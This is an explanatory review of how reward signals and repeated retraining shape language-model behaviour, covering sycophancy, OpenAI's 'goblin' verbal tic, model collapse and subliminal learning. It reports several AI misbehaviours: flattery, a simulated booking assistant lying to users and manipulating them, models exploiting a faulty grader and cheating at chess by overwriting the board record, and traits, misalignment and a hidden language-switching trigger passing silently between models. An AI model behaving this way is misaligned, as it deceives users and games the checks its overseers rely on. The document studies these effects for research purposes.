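A developer can also give ratings less weight, or mix them with other judgments. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgment, then selected the answers the preference model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of bad answers. So mixing in other judgments had diluted the bias seen in raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but training on this preference model would not remove the behaviour from a model that already had it.

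Changing who does the rating might help more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative raters and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user is wrong and the better answer corrects them. The small gap in Community Alignment is encouraging, but they did not test whether a model trained on rebalanced data flattered less. Using an AI judge would not necessarily avoid the problem either. When they trained a small model against an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness or empathy, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judge played those values down. They had picked the values most likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

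The most direct correction is to subtract points for unwarranted agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the bread example at w = 1, the penalty is 0.2, which equals the flattering answer's lead. They did not train a model with it, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The 2023 study of Claude 2 had obtained a smaller improvement with very little effort, by putting a request for truthful answers in front of the conversation that the preference model scored. Any penalty depends on a detector, which may miss subtle forms of agreement such as selective emphasis or a missing caveat, and a model trained against it may learn the forms it misses.

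In their simulated-user experiment, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Adding standard safety examples reduced the harm less, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, these examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests.

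## How did one verbal habit spread across several GPT-5 models?

Rewards that a developer designs can teach a model an unwanted habit, just as users' ratings can. OpenAI published an example on 29 April 2026. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models had increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to make one optional personality more playful. The habit did little harm, but mentions of goblins are much easier to count than flattery, so OpenAI could track them from one release to the next.

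### How OpenAI found the source

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, and the company was not alarmed at the time. OpenAI also says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

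Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and the explanation that "ovens are filthy little goblins".

With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, both OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger jump. This time the company looked at which conversations the creatures appeared in. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and each choice added its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy conversations accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate in other conversations. OpenAI reasoned that if the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across conversations.

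A prompt that asks for whimsy explains some of this, but not why mentions of goblins increased from release to release. OpenAI suspected its own training, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning rollouts containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither. Holding the task constant matters because a question about Tolkien will bring up goblins whatever the reward. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, whereas a reward with no bias either way would do so in roughly half. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the scores were.

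OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model did the scoring. Mother Jones mentions human evaluators, who do not appear in OpenAI's account.

One plausible reason for the bias is that a scorer usually judges answers to one prompt at a time. A single "little goblin" can be charming, as OpenAI concedes, and the scorer does not see the thousands of other answers that also contain one. A scorer can also miss repetition within a single answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a score for repeated phrases in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after one kind of reward training, which also led the model to insert stray foreign-language fragments into stories. A different design, which compared answers in pairs and trained the model in planned stages, lowered the score to 7.52. The paper attributes such repetition to judges that are insensitive to repeated wording. The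 experiment did not involve goblins, but it suggests that this kind of problem depends on how a developer builds the reward and is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to rollouts written under the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the goblin mentions occurred in other conversations. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, the company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

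This is compatible with goblins being heavily concentrated in one personality. Suppose goblins initially appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 of every 10,000 ordinary ones. (Only the ratio comes from OpenAI's figures.) If training multiplies both rates by five, they become 390 and 5. Two-thirds of all goblins still appear in Nerdy conversations, and most people still rarely see one, but ordinary users now see five times as many.

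The habit can transfer from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones because the same weights produce both, and only the system prompt differs. When reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make a playful Nerdy answer more likely, the Nerdy reward does not penalize the same change in ordinary answers.

A habit trained under one system prompt does not always spread to others, though. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this outside OpenAI by fine-tuning two small open models on answers that always mentioned goblins. They trained separate copies under different system prompts, including the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and then tested each copy under the other prompts. When they trained the habit under a persona prompt, it stayed there almost entirely, with the models mentioning goblins in an average of 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and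 0.4% under the others. When the training prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes this persona changes behaviour under all of them. They measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in a Llama model.

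Their most useful result for the OpenAI case is that a model's earlier training affected how far a habit spread. They first taught a model to mention goblins with no added system prompt, then taught it the same habit under a persona prompt. It then mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under the persona prompt and 68.0% under other prompts. After the first stage alone, the rate under the other prompts was 46.4%, so the persona training added more than 20 points under those prompts. Persona training on its own had spread the habit to almost no answers under other prompts. If OpenAI's models behave similarly, Nerdy training would spread the habit more once ordinary answers already contained some goblins.

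The comparison is imperfect because these models learned by imitating examples full of goblins, while OpenAI describes a habit that grew during reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues ran one reinforcement-learning experiment, on cheating in coding tasks. A model trained under a programmer's prompt learned to exploit a faulty grader. It did so in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. This supports OpenAI's remark that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays in the condition that produced it, although a programmer's prompt is probably closer to the default assistant than a nerdy persona is.

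### From one model to the next

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps, which can carry a habit further:

1. A reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. Reinforcement learning makes the word more common in rollouts.
4. The developer uses rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that trains on these examples uses the word even more readily.

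The fourth step can connect separate models. Until then, the habit exists only in one model's weights. Once the rollouts are in a set of fine-tuning examples, any later model trained on them can pick it up. If a developer reuses a Nerdy answer about dense bread without the Nerdy prompt, the new model learns to mention goblins in ordinary baking advice. OpenAI doesn't say whether its examples kept the prompt. The fifth step then feeds back into the third, because a model that already writes about goblins gives reinforcement learning more mentions of goblins to reward.

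GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit passed between models. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with that personality turned off. GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, so it can't have inherited the habit through its weights. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing the two words, and later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit.

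But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have been part of its reinforcement learning too. In that case, the reward could have produced the habit in several models separately, without any of them learning it from another's text. The goblins in the fine-tuning data are consistent with the feedback loop OpenAI describes, but the company doesn't say how many examples there were, which model wrote them or how GPT-5.5 would have behaved without them. As with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions retrained without each suspected cause.

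Users may have had little to do with the spread. The rollouts in OpenAI's loop come from training, so the loop did not depend on a release. Deployment exposed the problem. Complaints about GPT-5.1 prompted the first check, and a breakdown of ChatGPT's traffic pointed to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then used what it learned from its released models to change how it trained later ones, so feedback from deployment worked against the goblin habit.

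### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions of goblins and gremlins fell. If Nerdy users moved to other personalities and saw these words at the ordinary rate there, the retirement alone would have removed about two-thirds of all mentions. But it did not change the model's weights, so the model still mentioned goblins in ordinary answers. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. Such a filter is crude because it can also discard good answers, such as one about pigeons.

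These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI began testing the model in Codex, employees noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives an example in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless clearly relevant.

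The public learned of the instruction before it learned the cause. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI had posted the prompt, which contained the instruction twice, on GitHub as part of making Codex's code public. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, who noted that system prompts are usually as short as possible and assumed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction. OpenAI's later post included a command that starts Codex without it.

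An instruction suppresses a habit only in the products that include it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) reports that people first noticed the habit when they used OpenAI's model with OpenClaw, a separate tool for running AI agents. One user wrote that the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

Zhao and colleagues instead tested a method that acts during training. While teaching a model to mention goblins under one prompt, they penalised any change in its answers when it had no added system prompt. In Qwen3-4B, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% without weakening the habit under the training prompt. Mixing in answers the model had written before it learned the habit worked about as well, cutting the rate to 4.0%. So reusing model outputs can also help a developer contain a habit, provided the outputs are free of it. A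 company would still need to know which behaviour it wanted to confine, or apply the penalty to all personality training and accept some loss of useful learning.

### Later models and other developers

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a goblin count for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so it is unclear how well the filtering worked. Sam Altman has only joked that GPT-6 would get "extra goblins". ChatGPT may since have picked up other habits. In August 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* described unprompted swearing, which the writer's colleagues and people in two Reddit threads had also noticed. These few anecdotes can't establish that swearing became more common overall.

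The evidence from other companies is similar. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews such habits in models from eight developers, up to 1 October 2026. It defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern that has little to do with what the situation calls for. Users of xAI's Grok 4.7 complained of long preambles and recurring vocabulary, and one user reported recycled dialogue and praise after about 500 messages with a preview of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Most such posts lack full prompts and outputs, and nobody knows how many satisfied users stayed silent. Some blamed distillation for odd phrasing in another DeepSeek model, but Wu and colleagues treat this as speculation.

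Researchers have more carefully studied the best-known verbal tic, ChatGPT's overuse of "delve". *Why does ChatGPT delve so much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become more common in scientific abstracts and that GPT-3.5 overused. Its comparisons between models pointed to training on human preferences as a plausible cause, but its small study with human readers did not establish the mechanism.

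Wu and colleagues describe no other case in which a developer traced a verbal habit from a reward signal to a successor's training data. The nearest equivalent is from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which found that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model was needlessly repeating calls to software tools. Xiaomi released the model on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it with a version that repeated itself less, under the same name. Anyone tracking a model's habits from outside therefore needs to record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

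## When does repeated retraining amplify a trait, and when does it fade?

Developers often train a new model on a mixture of human text and text from its predecessor. Whether a trait grows over many rounds of this depends mainly on the share of human text in the mixture and on how much more often the developer or its users keep answers that show the trait than answers that don't. OpenAI has published neither number for its goblins, so the examples below use invented ones.

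### Copying alone

Write a for the share of human text, H for how often the trait appears in human text, and P(t) for how often it appears in the output of the model from round t. If data are unlimited and training is perfect, the next model reproduces the mixture:

P(t+1) = aH + (1 − a)P(t)

Subtracting H from both sides gives the gap between the model and human writers:

P(t+1) − H = (1 − a) × (P(t) − H)

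Each round of retraining multiplies the gap between the model's rate and the human rate by 1 − a, where a is the share of training text written by humans. Suppose a chatbot adds a compliment to 10% of its answers about bread, while human bakers do so in 1% of theirs. With a = 0.2, four-fifths of the training text comes from the previous model, but only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the gap is left after ten rounds. The model then adds a compliment to about 2% of its answers.

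The human share may shrink, since AI-written text could crowd it out. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that the gap closes completely only if the human shares of all the rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition and leave 9% of the gap after ten rounds. If the share halves each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), the sum is only 1, and about 29% of the gap never closes.

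Developers also tend to keep old data, which slows any change in a trait, including the fading of a habit already in the pool, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. If 20% of each batch is human text and the original pool was the size of one batch, about two-thirds of the gap between the model and human text remains after ten rounds, compared with 11% when the developer trains only on the newest mixture.

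### Adding selection

Now suppose that answers with the trait survive into the next training set k times as often as answers without it. Users might rate them higher, for instance, because people tend to like agreement. Without any human text, the trait's odds (its frequency divided by the frequency of its absence) grow by the same factor each round:

odds(t+1) = k × odds(t)

At k = 1.5, a trait in 1% of outputs reaches about 37% in ten rounds, and it eventually takes over completely. With human text in the mixture, the rule becomes

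P(t+1) = aH + (1 − a) × kP(t) / (1 + (k − 1)P(t))

where the fraction is the trait's share of the answers that survive selection. The table shows what happens when k = 1.5 and both human writers and the first model show the trait 1% of the time.

| Human share (a) | After ten rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Doubling the human share from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the final level by a factor of about twelve. While a trait is rare, the model's own contribution to the next round is roughly (1 − a)k times its current frequency. At a = 0.2 that multiplier is 1.2, so the trait feeds its own growth. At a = 0.4 it is 0.9, and the trait persists only because human text keeps topping it up. The tipping point is

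(1 − a)k = 1

which for k = 1.5 means a human share of one-third.

The table also shows that an early measurement can be misleading. At a = 0.2, the trait has covered only about a quarter of the distance to its final level after ten rounds. The growth would be even harder to detect if all the old data were kept. The trait would reach only about 1.9% in ten rounds but would still approach 41%, because old data slow the growth without changing the final level.

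Selection can also push a trait below its human level. Suppose 10% of human answers admit uncertainty, but raters dislike such answers, so the model's uncertain answers survive half as often as its confident ones. With a = 0.2, the model ends up admitting uncertainty in about 3.4% of its answers. Human text keeps the behaviour from vanishing but doesn't restore it to the human rate.

### What happens when people choose the outputs

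The tipping point is a simple case of a more general result that Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They started from the way people use image generators. Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. A later model trained on this dataset learns from its predecessor's output, as curated by users.

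In their mathematical version, the model produces K outputs and a person picks one, with higher-reward outputs more likely to be picked. Selection is stronger when there are more outputs to choose from. If people prefer a flattering answer to a plain one 60% of the time, and flattering answers are still rare, k is 1.2 when people choose between two answers, 1.33 with four, and close to 1.5 with very many.

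Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each model trains only on curated outputs, the average reward keeps rising until only the highest-reward outputs are left. They also show that when each curated output is picked from a very large number of candidates, t rounds of curation give the same result as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for departing from the original model has weight 1/t. Ten rounds of mild selection therefore have the same effect as one round of optimisation ten times as strong, which a developer could miss by checking only that each round is mild.

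Real data limit the drift. Suppose a is the share of training data that is real, and each selection picks one output from K. If (1 − a)K is less than 1, the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data however many rounds pass. This is the tipping point again under the worst possible selection, since picking one output from K can multiply its frequency by at most K. With four pictures to choose from, the condition requires more than 75% of the data to be real, but a smaller share is often enough in practice.

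Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a model that generates small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. When the reward favoured airplanes and there were no real data, the model was producing almost nothing else after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was an image classifier's confidence about a picture, whatever its class. The proportions still became steadily more uneven, because a classifier is more confident about some classes than others. OpenAI's reward for playfulness similarly favoured goblins. When two-thirds of the photographs used for retraining were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose. A developer may therefore be able to gain from selection without accepting all of its side effects.

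These results assume that users' tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. They used the same ten classes and kept the preferred half of 10,000 generated images in each round. With no real data and a simulated user who initially preferred airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of outputs to more than 95% in 20 rounds. With a user who initially preferred cats, cats took over. When 90% of the training data were real, both runs stayed close to an even split. The researchers ran most settings only once, although three repeat runs with another type of image model gave consistent results.

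Their theorem guarantees a single outcome, whatever the starting point, if the synthetic share is small enough. At the selection strength they used, that share must be below about one part in ten billion, yet their experiment was stable at 10%. They acknowledge that the limit is conservative, and it is too conservative to help a developer choose a mixture.

The choice of real data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten classes to keep at least 8% of the output each. An evenly balanced set of real images failed when it made up half of the training data, with the four classes ending at 6–8%. A set weighted towards those classes succeeded while making up only a third. Because real images of the four classes were expensive in this experiment, the weighted set cost slightly more than the balanced set that failed, but about a third less than a balanced set large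 enough to succeed. For a chatbot, this suggests that a modest number of human answers that correct a user's mistake could reduce flattery more than a much larger amount of ordinary web text.

Human data offer less protection if someone manipulates the choices. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers controlled some of the selection, and adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model. The simple formula explains why, since an attacker who raises k from 1.5 to 3 also raises the tipping point from one-third human text to two-thirds.

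### When the model changes the ratings

A model can also influence the scores that later versions learn from. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* uses the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the most promising ones more prominence, which makes people watch them longer. If s is what the video's quality contributes to watch time and β is the strength of the model's influence, the prediction f changes each round as

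f(t+1) = s + βf(t)

For β between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − β). At β = 0.9 it settles at ten times s, but the platform exaggerates every video by the same factor and so still ranks them correctly. The paper concludes that retraining eventually reveals quality even when the model's own influence is much stronger. Earlier work on performative prediction had proved convergence mainly for models with a weak influence on their data. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit unless the developer penalises large predictions or rescales them each round.

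This optimistic conclusion depends on β being the same for everything the model scores. Two videos of equal quality, one with β = 0.9 and the other with β = 0.5, would settle at 10s and 2s. The paper covers this case too, and notes that the stable point need not match the underlying signal. Chatbot ratings could behave similarly. If seeing flattery makes users like it more, but seeing corrections barely changes how much they like them, repeated training on their ratings will widen the gap, even if users liked both equally at first.

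### Model collapse

In the copying formula, a model that trains only on its predecessor's output (a = 0) never changes. But the best-known paper on the subject, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), found that models trained on earlier models' outputs first lose rare content and later converge on a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles the original data. The paper calls this model collapse.

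The two results differ because real datasets are finite. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentions a rare kind of flour, and the next model trains on 10,000 answers. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it, and if no other data come in, the flour disappears from the training data permanently. Shumailov and colleagues also attribute error to models too simple to represent the data and to training methods that fit the data imperfectly. Their proofs assume that each model trains only on the previous model's output and that the sample size stays fixed.

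They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta language model, on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and repeated the process for several generations. When no original data remained, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. But when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

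Random sampling removes variety slowly when datasets are large. With M independent answers per round, the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ on a given yes-or-no trait shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/M. Over ten rounds, that chance falls by about 18% with 50 answers per round and by about 0.001% with a million. Random loss is therefore unlikely to explain a change in a common habit between one frontier model and the next, though it could erase facts that appear only a few times.

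### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers do not normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data each round with adding to them, first in linear regression, where they could calculate the result exactly. If E is the error of the first model, which trains on real data, then after n rounds the error is

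E × n if new data replace old data

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds the error is 10E with replacement but only 1.55E with accumulation, because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool and the formula squares that fraction. If the developer instead replaces all the old data, including the real data, with an ever larger synthetic set, the error still rises without limit, though only logarithmically.

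They then trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation got worse when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but the error stayed level or fell when the new data was added to it. The same happened with a model that generates molecular structures. In a model that generates faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and later images lost details such as glasses.

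This result is only partly reassuring. An error that stops at 1.64E is still 64% higher than that of a model trained only on real data, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also criticises accumulation for letting in too much synthetic data and producing a worse final model than real data alone. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" text in the language experiment came from models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left simulating people's choices among the outputs to future work, so their result applies to accidental errors and does not rule out the growth of a habit that selection favours.

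They also point out that researchers use "collapse" for at least four things: error that grows without limit, convergence on a few outputs, convergence on uniform randomness, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. A habit of mentioning goblins belongs to the last kind. A model could mention them constantly and still predict ordinary text as well as ever.

### Can one human data point prevent collapse?

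*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026) studies exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. These models lose their variety when trained repeatedly on their own output with the standard fitting method. Adding a single outside data point can be enough to prevent this, even when the synthetic data are unlimited.

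The outside point has to be added in every round. It can make a difference because its effect and the random error from sampling are both very small, and both shrink in proportion as the synthetic dataset grows. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values) can prevent collapse on its own. In one of their examples, however, regularisation failed and adding one outside point per round succeeded.

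A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. Their formula gives the long-run distribution of the model's parameters, so it also shows how accurate the model would be. Suppose 1% of people show a trait. With one human data point per round, the trait's frequency in the model averages 1% over a very long time, but it is below 0.1% almost nine-tenths of that time and occasionally rises far above 1%. With 1,000 human points per round, it usually stays between about 0.6% and 1.4%. The number of human examples determines how closely the model follows human writing, regardless of the size of the synthetic dataset.

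Selection changes this because the human share, a, then matters most. A single human answer among a million makes a about one in a million, so any k noticeably above 1 will pass the tipping point. A developer could therefore have enough human data to prevent random loss but far too little to hold back a trait that users reward.

Jangjoo and colleagues warn that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and operate in a very different regime. According to Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, model collapse has not happened in a deployed AI system.

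### Selection that nobody intends

Trained models usually write with different word frequencies from those in their training data. Developers set a "temperature", which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely words, and a temperature below 1 makes common choices more common. If the choice is between two phrases, a temperature of 0.9 raises the odds to the power of 1/0.9. If each new model trains only on the last one's output, a phrase used 10% of the time falls to about 8% after one round and about 0.2% after ten, while a phrase used 60% of the time rises to about 76% after ten. This has the same effect as selecting for whichever phrase is already more popular, even though nobody rates the outputs.

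In the TinyStories experiment, when each generation's output replaced the previous training data, test error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences, so some of the damage may have come from favoring probable text rather than from sampling losses.

Unintended selection might also explain how social bias can grow. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. In each of five rounds, they had the model complete real biographies from their first 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.9, then continued training the same model on the results. The gap score, which measures how much better the model identified the profession of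 one gender than of the other, rose from 13.2 after training on human text to 15.8 after one round on synthetic text and 19.4 after five.

The effect depended on how the text was generated. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. Training on the human biographies had already raised the score from 10.3 to 13.2, slightly more than the first round of training on completed biographies did. That first-round rise alone is therefore weak evidence of amplification, though the rise over all five rounds on completed biographies was about twice as large.

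Proskurina and colleagues emphasise that bias worsened before standard measures showed serious damage. The first round supports this, since the gap score rose while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely moved. By the fifth round, though, MMLU had fallen from 42.1 to 32.1 with completed biographies and to 24.6 with whole ones. Perplexity improved throughout, but they measured it on each round's own training text, which may have become easier to predict. A developer who relied on perplexity alone would have thought the model was improving.

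### Why the formulas fit frontier models only loosely

The formulas assume that one model learns from its own output, but frontier models learn from the output of many. OpenAI lists three earlier models as sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and its web data include text from other companies' chatbots. If a rival's model lacks a given trait, its text dilutes that trait just as human text does. But if raters everywhere reward flattery, the rivals' text is flattering too, and less of the training data counteracts the trait than it seems. Wei and colleagues' review includes a study of several interacting models in which well-meant curation could backfire.

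The human share may be high in pre-training but very low in some parts of post-training, where selection can also be much stronger. In the earlier example of reinforcement learning on ratings, one round raised flattery from 10% of answers to 45%, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If a developer reused those answers as training examples, human text would have to make up more than 86% of the examples to avoid crossing the tipping point.

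Another assumption is that the next model learns only from data. This doesn't hold for models such as Cursor's Composer, which keeps its predecessor's weights. The length of a retraining round also varies widely. Ten rounds would take almost two years at the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, but about two days at Composer's pace.

H may not stay fixed either, because people pick up phrases from chatbots. In the safe-looking case in the table, with a = 0.4 and k = 1.5, a new habit would grow with each round of retraining if human writers came to use it more than a quarter as often as the model did. A developer who mistakes AI-written web pages for human ones has a similar problem, because the true value of a is lower than the developer thinks.

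k is unlikely to stay constant, though. Readers may tire of a verbal habit as it spreads, which could weaken selection and make the trait level off sooner than the formula predicts. Developers also intervene. OpenAI went from rewarding mentions of goblins to filtering them out, which took k from above 1 to nearly 0 for the affected data. The formulas apply only until readers or developers react to the trait.

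A developer could estimate k for a habit by counting how often it appears in the model's outputs before and after selection. OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward came close to this, but the company published only how the scores compared, not how often each kind of answer went into the fine-tuning examples.

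## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a trait can pass from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it, such as lists of numbers. Removing every example of a trait from the model-written data may therefore not get rid of it. In the retraining formulas, this filtering reduces k to 0, and the next model shows the trait no more often than human writers do, but that result holds only if the trait passes solely through examples of itself.

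### The experiment

Cloud and colleagues started with a model, called the base model. They gave one copy of it, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers and threw out any reply that contained anything else. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining replies. The student never received the instruction about owls.

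Even so, the student's answers to questions about animals shifted towards the teacher's favourite. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the published paper, a student trained on numbers from a GPT-4.1 teacher mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Teachers that wrote code also passed on their preferences.

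The researchers repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Its students became misaligned too, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. The same happened when the teacher wrote out step-by-step reasoning and the researchers kept only correct solutions with harmless reasoning. Students of well-behaved teachers did not become misaligned.

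Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed something by asking language models to find the hidden trait in the data and by reading many examples themselves. Neither method reliably found it.

The original team has since tested traits more complex than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess test in which a model faces an engine it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the record of the board. Their teacher cheated in every game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with at most 7.3% for students of control teachers and 10.9% for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on numbers, did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never for prompts with men's names.

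A student model's accuracy at counting letters in a phrase rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it learned from the answers to unrelated questions given by a teacher trained on that task. Some of these results depended on the set-up. In the chess experiment, for instance, students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 in which sycophancy passed from teacher to student in this way. If a flattering chatbot can pass on flattery when it writes only unit conversions for recipes, deleting its compliments from the training data won't be enough to keep its successors from learning to flatter.

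### The mathematics

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student model and its teacher started from the same weights, a small enough training step in which the student imitates the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training data are about.

Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small step D. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output, for whatever inputs the training data contain. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about

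JD

Training reduces this difference by converting it back into a change of weights, which means multiplying it by Jᵀ, the transpose of J. So the student moves in the direction

JᵀJD

To see whether this direction leads towards the teacher, take its product with D:

D · JᵀJD = |JD|²

The product is a square, so it is never negative. If it is positive, a small step brings the student closer to the teacher. If it is zero, the teacher's change did not affect its outputs on these inputs, so the student has nothing to learn from them.

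For example, a model might have two weights and one output, with D = (1, 2) and J = (3, −1), in small units. The teacher's output changes by 3 − 2 = 1, so the student moves in the direction (3, −1). Its first weight moves the same way as the teacher's and its second moves the opposite way, but the dot product of its direction with D is positive (3 − 2 = 1), so the student ends up slightly nearer to the teacher overall.

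The result is about weights, and it guarantees that the student picks up the trait only in a special case. If the teacher acquired its love of owls in one small training step, then D is the direction in which that preference grows fastest, and any movement whose product with D is positive strengthens it a little. Real teachers train for many steps, and once the teacher has moved far from the starting point, a student can match its outputs while its own weights move in directions unrelated to the hidden trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) also points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step, so it doesn't guarantee the outcome of a whole training run.

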